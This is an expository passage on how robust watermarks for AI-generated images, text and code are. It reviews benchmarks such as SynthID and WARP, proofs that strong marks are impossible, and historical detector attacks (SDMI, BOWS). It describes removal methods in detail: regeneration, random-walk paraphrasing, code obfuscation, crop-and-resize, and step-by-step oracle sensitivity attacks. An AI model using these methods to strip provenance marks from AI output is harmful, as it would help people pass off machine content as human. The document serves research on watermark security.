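One way designers have repaired the loss of alignment is to add a *template*, an extra pattern that carries no message but shows how the picture was rotated or stretched. MaXsive, a recent mark for diffusion models, uses an X-shaped template and a separate channel for the message. A template uses up some of the change designers can make to a picture before people notice, and it gives an attacker another pattern to look for.

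Another repair is to put the mark into features that stay the same when a picture is shifted, rotated or resized. Shifting a picture sideways doesn't change the strengths of the waves that make it up. If a program redraws those strengths on a grid of angles and logarithmic distances, a rotation or a change of size becomes a shift, which a second transform can remove in the same way. Engineers call this the Fourier–Mellin transform. It leaves less room for the message, because the method discards the information about where things are and cannot store any of the message there.

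*Error correction* adds redundancy to the payload, as Gaussian Shading does by repeating its bits. Even three copies of each bit cut a 10% error rate to less than 3%, but they leave room for only a third as much payload.

Text marks such as the green list keep their alignment when someone inserts a sentence, because the pattern for each word depends only on the words just before it. This dependence also makes them vulnerable to scattered edits.

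A designer can also make the mark stronger. StegaStamp, a watermark from 2020, can survive printing and photographing, but human raters saw more flaws in pictures marked with it than in those marked with any other method that Google compared with its own.

### Everyday changes in the latest tests

Most people who damage a watermark aren't trying to remove it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes routine compression, cropping and resizing from deliberate removal. Even an innocent screenshot can resize, crop and recompress a picture.

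Google has published the most detailed results on this kind of change for a mark in wide use. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) marked 10,000 photographs with the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. They applied 30 changes that are easy to make on a phone or computer, first at random strengths and then at the most severe strength in each range. They set the detection threshold so that the false alarm rate, averaged over the severe changes, was 1 in 1,000, and repeated the test with seven other marks. The table gives the share of marked pictures that the detectors found.

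| Change, at its most severe | SynthID | Seven other marks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 99.96% | 81–100% |
| Colour | 100% | 66–99.8% |
| Rotation, cropping and other spatial changes | 99.97% | 15–76% |
| Combinations | 98.06% | 4–56% |
| All 30 changes | 99.72% | 54–83% |

Like the watermarks of 1998, the other watermarks failed against geometric changes and combinations of changes. SynthID's results show that training can largely solve both problems for everyday changes. But Google chose the list of changes itself, and part of SynthID's lead may come from training on a wider range of them than its rivals did.

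The message inside the mark is less durable than the mark itself. Under the most severe combinations of distortions, SynthID's detector read 89.5% of the 136 payload bits correctly, so about 14 were wrong on average. Google tested without error correction, which would recover some of those bits but shorten the message the mark can carry. A mark that only identifies a picture as made by AI can therefore survive changes that destroy a record of which company or customer made it.

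A wider comparison, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable view of the field. It tested 32 marks against 34 kinds of damage, using 1,000 pictures from each of two collections. Many modern marks tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops. But nearly three decades after StirMark, rotation by anything other than a right angle still defeated many otherwise robust marks. Those that best withstood such rotation generally had an explicit way to recover alignment.

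Their exact percentages may be unreliable because Abud and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 1 in 10,000 by calculation, assuming that each bit read from an unmarked picture is like a fair coin flip. Gowal and colleagues consider such calculations misleading and measured false alarms on real pictures instead. The weakness to rotation does not depend on this assumption, since the same marks did well against other changes.

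Ordinary use can also put a second mark on top of the first, as when someone edits one company's picture with another company's tool. Abud and colleagues found that a mark usually survived when a different method added the second mark, but seldom when the same method did. Marks made with a secret key could survive the same method if the second mark used a different key, but most of the trained marks had no key. Overwriting matters more as companies share a system, as Google and OpenAI now do. The new mark would still identify the picture as AI output but might point to the wrong source.

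### When the attacker can make a new picture

In the 1990s, anyone who wanted to remove a watermark from a song without losing the music had to keep most of its sound. Cox and colleagues relied on this when they put the watermark in the parts of the work that mattered most.

Generative models have weakened that link. A model can destroy the fine detail of a marked picture and fill in new detail that looks just as good. The people, objects and layout remain recognisable, but many of the pixel values that carried the mark are gone. The attacker doesn't need to know where the mark was or how it worked.

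A language model can do the same to a text by rewording it. Suppose it changes half the words at random, and the mark ties each word to the four before it, as Google's does. Only one word in 32 then survives with the four before it intact. A score of 10 would fall to about 0.3, and the detector would need about 1,000 times as much text to get back to 10. Translators and copy editors can do similar damage without meaning to remove the mark.

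Researchers began to include regeneration in their benchmarks. *Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (Petitcolas and Anderson, 1999) had proposed a common set of attacks that any system should survive. *WAVES* (2024) did something similar for AI pictures, with 20 attacks in three groups: distortion, regeneration, and *adversarial* attacks, which compute small changes designed to mislead a neural network. Its main comparison covered only three marks, Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp. Gowal and colleagues point out that the benchmark left out several common kinds of noise.

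"Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, invited teams to remove watermarks from pictures while preserving their quality. Competitors knew the watermarking method in one track but not in the other. The winners, Fahad Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. The contest therefore gave little support to the idea that keeping a method secret would protect it.

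Regeneration also did the most damage in the tests by Abud and colleagues. Marks added to finished pictures fared worst, because the new content largely replaced the signal. Marks embedded in a diffusion model's starting noise, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up much better, though none withstood every test.

Google marks finished pictures because it wants one system for all its present and future models, which marks in the starting noise cannot provide. This puts SynthID in the class generally more vulnerable to regeneration. Gowal and colleagues say they made it robust to weak regeneration models, but the detection rates in the table cover only everyday changes. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

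Two studies for the European Commission reach similar conclusions. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, finds that heavy compression combined with geometric changes still breaks many video marks. He finds it hard to conceive of any method that fully withstands regeneration, expects an arms race, and recommends monitoring how easily unskilled people can obtain removal tools. Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, recall watermarking's traditional motto, "Keep Honest People Honest", and describe the old conflict between robustness, audibility and capacity. They also note that the lack of common tests makes commercial products hard to compare.

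By that standard, the best current marks are better than those of 1998. A person who posts an AI picture without caring about its label will probably leave a good mark intact. Regeneration has made removal easier for someone determined to do it, and the theorems on robustness suggest that better engineering can only partly prevent this. But Abud and colleagues found that programs for sharpening and restoring pictures also erased some marks, so people who only want a clearer photograph may remove its mark too.

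### The traces that removal leaves

Removing a mark may not be enough to pass off an AI picture as an ordinary one. If the removal leaves recognisable traces, an investigator can look for those instead.

In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a neural network for each of six removal methods to distinguish processed pictures from clean ones. On pictures not used in training, every network detected at least 99% of the processed ones at a false alarm rate of about 1%. In a separate test of 750 pictures processed by five of the methods, 547 had lost their watermark, but the networks identified all but one of the 750 as processed.

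The networks evidently detect the processing, whether or not it removes the mark. One method removed the mark from only 2 of 186 pictures, yet the network for that method flagged 99.8% of its output. Such a detector cannot recover the lost mark or identify the company whose model made the picture.

*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), by contrast, reports that removal with diffusion models left no obvious consistent traces. Both findings can be true if the traces are too faint to notice but regular enough for a network to learn from many examples. *RemTraceNet* (2026) describes a detector that needs only a few examples of a removal method, though an investigator must still have some idea of which method to look for.

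A platform would usually not know which method was used, so Goonatilake and Ateniese also trained one network on all six. It caught 97.6% of processed pictures at a false alarm rate of about 1%. If a platform tested a million ordinary pictures and 1,000 from which someone had removed a mark, it would correctly flag 976 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the network caught 82% of processed pictures, and a little under half of the platform's flags would be right. A flag might then justify looking more closely at a picture, but not accusing someone of removing a mark.

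Compression weakens the evidence further. For one removal method, detection at the stricter false alarm rate fell from 98.3% to about 28% after stronger JPEG compression, which often happens when people share pictures. Goonatilake and Ateniese also tested lighter, harmless versions of the same processing, and their networks flagged between 0.4% and 4% of those pictures. They did not establish whether the networks would flag a genuine photograph that someone had put through a strong AI enhancer.

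Attackers can also adapt. When Goonatilake and Ateniese altered processed pictures to evade detection by one network, they succeeded 99.97% of the time, but a newly trained network could again distinguish the altered pictures from clean ones. They then searched for pictures that would pass every test at once. Of 30 results, 26 had lost the mark but still showed traces of removal, and the other four showed no traces but still had the mark.

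In principle, a mark can still be removed without leaving traces. In the simplest case that Goonatilake and Ateniese consider, part of a picture's fine detail is equivalent to a string of random bits, which carry the mark. A remover that replaces them with new random bits produces pictures with exactly the same statistics as unmarked ones, so no test can tell the two apart. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a real image generator, where the remover would have to learn which details can vary and how they vary in unmarked pictures.

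In some cases simpler edits may be enough. Goonatilake and Ateniese cite work in which cropping and resizing a picture erased an undetectable watermark while leaving the picture visually close to the original. A forensic detector might well recognise these edits, but that wouldn't show that a watermark had been removed, because people often crop and resize unmarked pictures.

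## Proved limits on how much change a mark can survive

Tests can only show which known attacks a mark survives. Around 2000, information theorists began to ask what a designer could guarantee against every attack, including unknown ones. They found that a mark can survive any attack that changes the work by less than a set amount. In 2023, computer scientists proved that, under two assumptions, no mark can survive every attack that leaves the work as good as before. The two results are compatible because they measure change differently.

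### Watermarking as a game

O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, treated watermarking as a game between someone who hides a message in a work and someone who tries to destroy the message. Each may change the work only by a limited amount. The *capacity* is the highest rate, in bits per sample, at which the message can be recovered reliably whatever the attacker does within that limit. Below that rate, the designer can make the chance of misreading the message as small as they like by using a long enough work.

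Cohen and Lapidoth worked out a simple case in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, parts of which they presented in 2000. The rules are:

1. The host is a long list of random numbers from a normal distribution with variance *σ²*.
2. The embedder uses a secret key to hide a message in the numbers. The average squared change may not exceed *D₁*.
3. The attacker sees the marked list and knows the method, but not the key or the host. The attacker's average squared change may not exceed *D₂*.
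4. The decoder has the key, but neither the host nor any knowledge of the attack, and tries to read the message.

If the attacker can only add noise that does not depend on the marked list, the capacity is

*C = ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂)*

If the embedder and attacker have equal limits, each number can carry half a bit. If the attacker's limit is ten times the embedder's, the capacity falls to about 0.07 bits, but it stays above zero however much noise the limit allows.

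The variance of the host does not appear in the formula, even though the decoder has no access to the host. In spread-spectrum marking, the host acts as noise and drowns out a weak mark. But the embedder has access to the host, so it can prepare many patterns for each message and use one that suits the host. The decoder finds the pattern closest to what it received and looks up that pattern's message.

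An attacker who can do more than add noise does best by shrinking the marked numbers and then adding noise, which is roughly what good lossy compression does. In the earlier worked example, the mark had an amplitude of 1 and the host a standard deviation of 10, so *D₁* is 1 and *σ²* is 100. If *D₂* is also 1, the capacity is 0.496 bits per sample, so 10,000 samples would carry almost 5,000 bits. The simple spread-spectrum scheme could barely carry ten. If *D₂* is 100, which makes the attack as strong as the host, 10,000 samples would carry about five bits. The capacity reaches zero only when *D₂* is 121, which allows the attacker to replace any marked recording with silence.

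*Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* also showed that many existing systems operated far below capacity, so better engineering could in principle have achieved much more. But the guarantee depends on conditions that real works and attackers may not meet.

The limits have to hold for every work, because Cohen and Lapidoth proved that the capacity is zero if the limits only have to hold on average. An attacker with a *D₂* of 1 could then replace about one recording in a hundred with silence and leave the rest alone, so the error rate would never fall below about 1%. A mark that works 99% of the time may still be useful, but it doesn't meet the theory's standard.

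A Gaussian host is also the easiest to mark among hosts of equal variance. Cohen and Lapidoth give the example of a host with only two values, such as +10 and −10, where an attacker can erase all subtle changes by rounding every marked number to the nearer value. Text is closer to this case than to the Gaussian one, because a word, unlike a number, can't be changed by 1%. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to language models that write a block of text at a time, and derives the exact capacity for its model of such text.

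### A walk that forgets the mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, dropped the limit on distance. A student with a marked essay does not need to keep its wording or even its argument, only to end up with an unmarked essay that would get the same grade. They call a mark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and *weak* if it resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong marks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

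- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer responds to the prompt as well as the marked one does.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker repeatedly makes a random change and keeps it only if the answer is still as good. Mathematicians call this a random walk. Shuffling cards is another example. One shuffle leaves much of the original order, but enough shuffles remove all trace of it. Similarly, after enough changes, the chance of arriving at any particular answer no longer depends on the marked answer. It depends only on how the attacker makes and judges the changes, which the key did not influence.

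The detector therefore treats the final answer like one written by somebody who never saw the marked text. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail to flag it about 999 times in 1,000. Reducing the false alarm rate makes a miss even more likely.

In its simplest version, the theorem guarantees success only about half the time, because it does not cover marked answers of below-median quality. If the second assumption also holds for weaker answers, the success rate approaches the maximum. The attacker does not need to know the key or the marking method, or to have a model as good as the one that wrote the answer. An attacker with an equally good unmarked model could use that model instead of removing the mark.

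Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against three text marks in 200-token continuations of news articles. A small language model repeatedly replaced a few words, and other models rejected changes that made the text worse. The average score for the green-list mark fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6. The average fell from 8.2 to 1.5 for a version with one fixed green list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distortion-free mark. After the attack, all three averages were below 1.645, the threshold for a false alarm rate of 5%.

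GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the texts before and after. On a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no strong preference, the texts from which the attack had removed the mark averaged between −0.07 and −0.09. When the small model wrote whole articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text every time, so the attack's success depended on its own judging step. A similar attack removed two image marks by repainting small random squares, with a slight loss of quality.

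### Judging quality and reaching other answers

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on three text marks. Each walk made up to 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole text. On average, the walks removed the mark in 26% of cases. Volunteers then checked a sample of the texts that had lost their mark and found that most had become worse. Excluding those lowered the success rate to about 10%.

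Poor judging was part of the reason. The best automatic judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, misjudged nearly one edit in five, and these errors add up over a long walk. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that checking an answer is no harder than writing one. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that checking may be harder for language models, because their training teaches them to produce plausible text but rarely shows them how people criticise and revise drafts. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and both groups expect better judges to help the attacker.

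The walks also did not come close to hiding which text they started from. Harel-Canada and colleagues used language models to identify which of two original texts a changed text came from, and in all 4,555 tests at least one model was correct. This is strong evidence that the walks were too short for the theorem to apply, but it doesn't show that the marks were safe, because a text can lose its mark long before it loses its recognisable subject and structure. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the marks in 75% of cases, or 49% after adjusting for the quality losses that the volunteers found.

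One method of rewriting a whole document took 213 seconds per step, so a longer walk of 100 steps would take about six hours. Few people would spend that long on an essay, but they usually don't need to, because swapping in synonyms can be enough, as OpenAI's tests of textGrain showed. The random walk matters mainly because it works against marks that nobody has invented yet, and faster attacks exist for many current ones.

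Small edits may not connect all the good answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits. Many of the stories in between would be an incoherent mixture, which a strict judge would reject, so the walk would stay on an "island" of similar stories. An attacker could reach other islands by making larger edits or accepting a few bad drafts along the way. Even a walk confined to one island would remove a mark if the island contained enough good unmarked stories.

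Some prompts have only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. The walk then has no other good answer to move to, but the model also has no choice of answers in which to hide a mark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit this by adding an arbitrary condition to the prompt. If a prompt has a million good answers, the attacker could add a condition that about one in a million satisfies. A model able to meet the condition would have almost no choice left in which to hide a mark. They offered this only as a thought experiment, since the models of 2023 could not follow such conditions.

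An attacker can judge changes to computer code more reliably, because tests can check whether a program still works. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disappearing Ink*, adapted the random walk to code, using changes that leave a program's behaviour intact, such as renaming variables or adding lines that do nothing. They proved that where a long enough walk ends barely depends on which of the reachable programs it started from. They had to assume that a detector flags ordinary programs equally often in each group of programs reachable from one another, and in experiments this held for 96% of 1,620 groups.

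Existing *obfuscation* tools, which make code hard to read, then reduced detection of three marks to near chance. For each of the two programming languages tested, at least one tool left a marked program no more than 60% likely to score higher than an unmarked one. Obfuscated code runs as before, but that is not always enough for an attacker, because a teacher who received it as homework would have reason to be suspicious.

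### When half the bits have changed

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) derives a numerical limit on how much change a mark can survive, which the theorem on random walks does not provide. It treats the mark as a *codeword*, a string of symbols that the detector checks for using the key. If each symbol can take *q* values, no detector with a low false alarm rate can reliably find the mark once an attacker can change more than *1 − 1/q* of the symbols. For bits, the limit is one half.

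To prove this, suppose an attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss. About half the tosses will match the original bits, so the attack changes only about half of them. The result is a random string, unrelated to the mark. A detector robust to this attack would have to report a mark in that string, but then it would also report marks in random strings that were never marked, so its false alarm rate would be high. Allowing more false alarms doesn't solve the problem, since a detector that flags 10% of random strings would still miss the mark about 90% of the time after this attack.

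Detection is possible in principle just below the limit. Francati and colleagues describe a scheme that uses the key as the codeword and counts the bits that differ from it. With 16,384 bits, an unrelated string differs from the key in about 8,192, with a standard deviation of 64. If an attacker flips 45% of a marked string's bits at random, about 7,373 differ, which is almost 13 standard deviations below the number expected by chance.

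They then tested an undetectable image mark by Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, which hides a codeword in the signs of the 16,384 numbers in a diffusion model's starting noise. The mark survived blurring, added noise and colour changes, which flipped at most 26% of the signs, and heavy JPEG compression, which flipped about 32%. Next, they cropped 15 pixels from each side of a 512-pixel-wide picture and enlarged the rest to the original size. The picture looked almost the same, but about half the signs flipped, and the detector never found the mark in more than 1,000 trials.

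The theorem covers random, independent changes to the symbols, and Francati and colleagues acknowledge that cropping and resizing is not that kind of change. Judging by their figures, a different detector might have found the mark. In the picture they describe in detail, 48.07% of the signs had flipped. If the flips were independent, that would still be almost five standard deviations below the 50% expected by chance, and a detector supplied with the exact codeword could pick up the difference. But this scheme draws a fresh codeword for each picture to keep the mark undetectable, which makes detection harder.

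Alignment was probably the larger problem. When Francati and colleagues cropped the picture and filled the border with black instead of enlarging the rest, only about 17% of the signs flipped. A detector that shrank the attacked picture to its original scale and restored the missing border might therefore find the mark again. StirMark caused the same kind of failure in 1997, and the repair again brings extra false alarms.

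For text, the limit on symbols has little practical meaning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it is 99.998%, and a text with that many random replacements is gibberish. The proofs that a text mark will survive cover far smaller changes. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) gives an undetectable mark that survives a bounded share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, provided that the text has enough randomness per token. The guaranteed share shrinks roughly with the seventh power of that randomness, so halving the randomness cuts the share by a factor of about 128. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a similar result for more predictable text, but its bound on the share of edits multiplies 1/17 by other small factors. Marks may survive more than these proofs guarantee, but a thorough paraphrase changes far more of the text than the guarantees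 cover.

### Small changes and equally good substitutes

In the Gaussian game, everything the attacker can produce lies within a fixed distance of the marked work, so the embedder can keep the patterns for different messages far enough apart that no permitted attack turns one into another. In the random walk, the attacker may produce any good answer to the prompt. The set of good answers doesn't depend on the key, and nearly all of them are unmarked.

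The older theory leads to the same conclusion when the attacker may substitute a different work. Two unrelated lists of numbers from the Gaussian example, each with a variance of 100, have an average squared difference of 200. Replacing one with the other therefore exceeds 121, the limit at which the capacity falls to zero. Such a substitution may be acceptable for essays, since a reader may find two equally good even if they share almost no sentences.

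Numerical distance can also be large when the content is the same. Cropping and enlarging a picture moves most of its details to different pixels, which can produce a large squared difference even if a viewer barely notices the change. A distance limit high enough to allow this would also allow a good deal of visible damage.

In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) built a mark into a diffusion model's starting noise. They proved that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better at removing the mark than someone who adds plain random noise √2 times as strong. The result holds even if the attacker has many marked pictures and can submit a batch of queries to the detector. But the limit applies to changes in the starting noise that the detector recovers, and the tests by Francati and colleagues showed that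 a minor edit to a picture can change that noise drastically.

A designer can try to avoid the problem by putting the mark in what the picture shows. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) generates several pictures for each prompt, groups them by content, and uses a key to select which one to release. Someone who asks for a dog in a park might get a brown dog beside a bench because the key selected that scene. Compression or a new filter would leave the dog and the bench in place. An attacker who sees only the picture cannot tell which details came from the prompt and which the model added, so changing them risks making the picture unfit for its purpose.

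This protection is weaker against the person who wrote the prompt. A swindler who asked for a picture of a dog in a park knows that the dog's colour and the bench can change. A student who asked for an essay likewise knows which details are dispensable. In many cases where people want to hide the use of AI, the person removing the mark also wrote the prompt.

A mark in the meaning also needs prompts that permit many different meanings. Yossef and colleagues call this variety *semantic entropy*, and it is high when two independent answers to the same prompt are unlikely to resemble each other closely. A thousand photographs of the same scene from slightly different angles vary a lot in their pixels but very little in their meaning.

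*PASA* (2026), a paper on text marks, gives an exact formula for the lowest possible share of misses when a mark must survive any change that keeps a text's meaning. It sorts texts into groups with the same meaning. If the groups have probabilities *p₁, p₂, …* and the false alarm rate is *α*, the lowest share is the sum of *pᵢ − α* over all groups with a probability above *α*. The formula assumes that the mark leaves the probabilities unchanged.

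If a prompt has 100 equally likely meanings and the operator accepts one false alarm in 1,000, each meaning adds 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009 to the minimum miss rate, so the detector misses at least 90% of marked texts. It could catch them all only if the prompt had at least 1,000 equally likely meanings. Sorting the texts more finely than by meaning would create more groups, but the mark would then survive fewer kinds of rewriting.

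Yossef and colleagues face a similar limit, because the detection rate for one picture cannot exceed the number of candidates times the false alarm rate. With 32 candidates and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the detector can find the mark in at most 3.2% of single pictures. Several pictures from the same source provide much more evidence. In the team's tests, a marked picture scored higher than an unmarked one 92% of the time, and for batches of ten the figure rounded to 100%. Such a mark could help a platform investigate an account that posts many AI pictures, but could rarely settle where a single picture came from.

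How much of the older guarantee applies to AI depends on what the attacker needs to keep. Someone who pirates a song needs that particular recording, so a limit on distortion describes much of their situation, although StirMark showed that numerical distance is a poor measure of what people notice. A student who needs an essay, or a swindler who needs a convincing picture, can often accept a different one, and then no limit on distortion applies.

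Zhang and colleagues still see a use for weak marks where nobody tries hard to remove them, such as in keeping AI-generated text out of training data. They also think weak marks can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, but do not expect the marks to stop a determined attacker.

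## What a detector gives away

An attacker on a random walk cannot tell when the mark is gone, so the theorem requires a walk long enough to erase every trace of the marked work. With access to a detector, the attacker can stop at the first version in which it finds no mark. The detector's answers may also reveal the hidden pattern, which the attacker can then subtract with far less harm to quality. Cryptographers call a program an *oracle* if an attacker can query it repeatedly without seeing how it works. Public detectors and players that refuse to play marked discs are all oracles.

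### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to attack four of its watermarks. SDMI wanted players and other devices to screen out copied songs. As Craver, McGregor and colleagues explain in *Reading Between the Lines*, a device was to reject a marked song if somebody had compressed it, as people did before sharing music online. They assumed that this required two marks. A robust one would show that the song was protected, and a fragile one would break when somebody converted the song to a format such as MP3. A device that found only the robust mark would refuse the song.

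The contest lasted about three weeks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied three two-minute clips: an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a different song with the mark. Contestants had to produce a version of the third clip that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could submit attempts to an online oracle and learn only whether they had succeeded. SDMI did not explain how the marks worked or release the embedding software or the detectors. A real pirate would have had more to work with, such as a player containing a detector.

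A team from Princeton, Rice University and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, led by the computer scientist Edward Felten, defeated all four marks, according to the oracles. The team learned most of what it needed by comparing the marked and unmarked versions of the first song. Technology B had cut narrow notches in the sound near 2,800 Hz and 3,500 Hz, so the team filled them with random values. Technology C had added short bursts near 1,350 Hz. The team defeated it by filtering out that band, and also by shifting the pitch about a quarter-tone, which moved the bursts away from 1,350 Hz.

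Technology A was harder to understand but no harder to remove. For each short stretch of the first song, the team calculated how marking had changed every frequency, then reversed those changes in the third clip. They worked out the design only afterwards. The mark was mainly pairs of faint echoes, with delays of 0.5 to 1.75 milliseconds that changed 50 times a second. The sequence of delays appeared to repeat about every third of a second and was probably the key. Using these details, the team searched patents and found one held by a company that had since become part of Verance, one of the firms with a mark in the contest.

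The team defeated Technology F with the kind of misalignment that StirMark had exploited three years earlier. They delayed the sound by an amount that rose and fell every 3.3 seconds and never exceeded 0.6 milliseconds.

The oracles mainly confirmed these successes, which came mostly from comparing matching clips with and without the watermark. AI companies can avoid releasing such pairs by marking every picture before anyone outside sees it. But if a company lets outsiders run its embedder, they can mark a picture of their own and compare the two versions.

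### Disputed results and a legal threat

SDMI received 447 submissions and decided not to comment until it had evaluated them all, according to Stereophile's *Claims and Counterclaims in SDMI Hack Challenge*. Verance's chairman, David Leibowitz, denied the team's claim. Much of the argument was about sound quality, which SDMI tested with expert listeners it called "golden ears". Craver and colleagues report that both attacks on technology C passed this test, but acknowledge continuing debate about the others. They expected that more marked music to study would let them refine their attacks until these harmed the sound no more than the marks did.

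Scott Craver, then a graduate student at Princeton, told Stereophile that the test should be whether the result was good enough for the common pirate. That is the right standard for copy control, because a flaw that only a recording engineer would notice doesn't stop people from sharing a song.

On 9 April 2001 Matthew Oppenheim, secretary of the SDMI Foundation and a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America, warned Felten not to publish. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that he threatened action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts circumventing copy protection. The team had turned down the prize money, which came with a confidentiality agreement, but had accepted click-through terms to get the clips. Oppenheim pointed out in his letter that Verance's mark was already in commercial use on DVD-Audio discs,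 so publication could endanger music already on sale.

Felten announced on 26 April that the team would not present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh that day. By then the letter had leaked, and websites were reproducing it and the paper. The USENIX Security conference published the paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (2001), later that year.

The paper by Craver and colleagues cites Kerckhoffs's criterion, a principle from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They add that relying on a secret method makes even less sense when its owner has patented it. The draft they had planned to present in Pittsburgh also predicted that no public watermark scheme meant to prevent copying would succeed. The later version omits that prediction.

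A secret key has an advantage over a secret design because the owner can replace a key and carry on. But the key has to be long enough. SDMI's challenge also included a technology that used a short signal to authenticate each CD, and the team found only 16 bits of data in it. Anyone with a working player could have tried all 65,536 possibilities. The team could not confirm this because the oracle for that technology rejected even SDMI's own correct examples.

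### Learning the pattern one answer at a time

Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz had warned in 1997 that a public detector could give away a mark even to someone with no unmarked copy. Linnartz, Marten van Dijk and Ton Kalker analysed the method, now known as the *sensitivity attack*, the following year. It works like this on the spread-spectrum mark from the worked example, with 10,000 samples, an intact score of 10 and a threshold of 5:

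1. The attacker damages a test copy until the detector only just reports a mark. Nobody will ever listen to this copy, so its quality doesn't matter.
2. The attacker raises one sample by a fixed amount. If the hidden chip at that position is +1, the total rises and the answer is still yes. If the chip is −1, the total falls and the answer changes to no.
3. The attacker restores the sample and does the same with the next one.
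4. After 10,000 queries the attacker knows every chip, and can subtract the pattern from the undamaged marked work.

An attacker can determine each chip separately from one answer, instead of guessing the whole pattern, which would be hopeless with 2^10,000 possibilities. A mark twice as long therefore takes only twice as many queries. At one query a second, the attack takes less than three hours.

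An attacker can also stop before learning all the chips and accept some loss of quality. To bring the score below 5, the attacker has to reduce the total by about 5,000. Someone who knows all the chips can do this by changing every sample by 0.5, half the amplitude of the mark. Someone who knows only 1,000 chips has to change those samples by 5 each, which causes ten times as much total squared error.

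Real detectors rarely just add up products, but the attack does not require them to. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) uses a version that assumes nothing about the detector's design. The program picks a random change to the picture and finds the exact strength at which the detector stops finding the mark. It then adjusts the change slightly at one pixel after another, checking each time whether the mark disappears at a lower or higher strength. The results show how to remove the mark with the smallest change to the picture.

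### The BOWS contests

Comesaña and Pérez-González attacked the mark used in "Break Our Watermarking System" (BOWS), a contest that ran from December 2005 to June 2006. The organisers published three marked pictures and an online detector with a daily limit on queries. Contestants had to remove the marks while changing the pictures as little as possible. The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, averaged over the three pictures. The minimum score, 30, corresponds to a typical change of about 8 grey levels out of 255 per pixel, and each additional 10 decibels cuts the squared error to a tenth.

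For the first three months, the organisers kept the marking method secret. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes how the winners of that stage worked it out from the detector's answers. They submitted pictures, each damaged so badly that the mark should have survived only if the organisers had used one particular method. The detector still found the mark in one barely recognisable picture, which suggested that the method divided pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The winners then erased different frequencies from every block to identify the 12 per block that the detector used. The detector relied on 49,152 values in each picture, but amplifying four of them was enough to defeat it on the first picture.

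Craver and colleagues say that a person who knows the common marking methods can identify the one in use with dozens of queries. Their automated version needed about 1,000 queries to estimate the threshold of a simple test detector. Another team instead learned the method through what Comesaña and Pérez-González call "social engineering".

The organisers made the method public for the last three months of the contest. The table compares the results of the two stages with those of Comesaña and Pérez-González, who did not compete because one of them sat on the steering committee.

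| Attack | Knowledge of the method | Average quality | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of the first stage | Deduced from the detector's answers | 39.2 dB | 2.8 grey levels |
| John Earl's sensitivity attack, about 1,500 queries | Not published at the time | About 36 dB | 3.9 grey levels |
| Andreas Westfeld, winner of the second stage | Published | 58.1 dB | 0.3 grey levels |
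| Guessing the key | Published | 55.5 dB | 0.4 grey levels |
| Blind sensitivity attack with unlimited queries | None used | 57.2 dB | 0.4 grey levels |

The jump from 39 to 58 decibels came after the method was published, but the blind attack did almost as well without using any knowledge of it. The blind attack did need millions of queries, because a full pass searches separately for the boundary at each of the 262,144 pixels. Comesaña and Pérez-González could run that many because they had already found the key and built a copy of the detector on their own computers. During the contest, the limit on queries probably protected the pictures more than the secrecy of the method did.

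They had found the key by trying one number after another in software that one of the method's inventors had put online. After nine days on a shared computer, the program reached key number 7168, which decoded the same message, "BOWS*", from all three pictures. Anyone with the key can also add the mark to other pictures.

But in their best results, the attacked pictures lay so close to the detector's boundary that a little smoothing could push them back across it. When a reviewer captured the pictures from the paper's PDF and tested them, the detector found the mark again. An attacker who expects a platform to resize or compress a picture has to move it further past the boundary, which lowers its quality somewhat.

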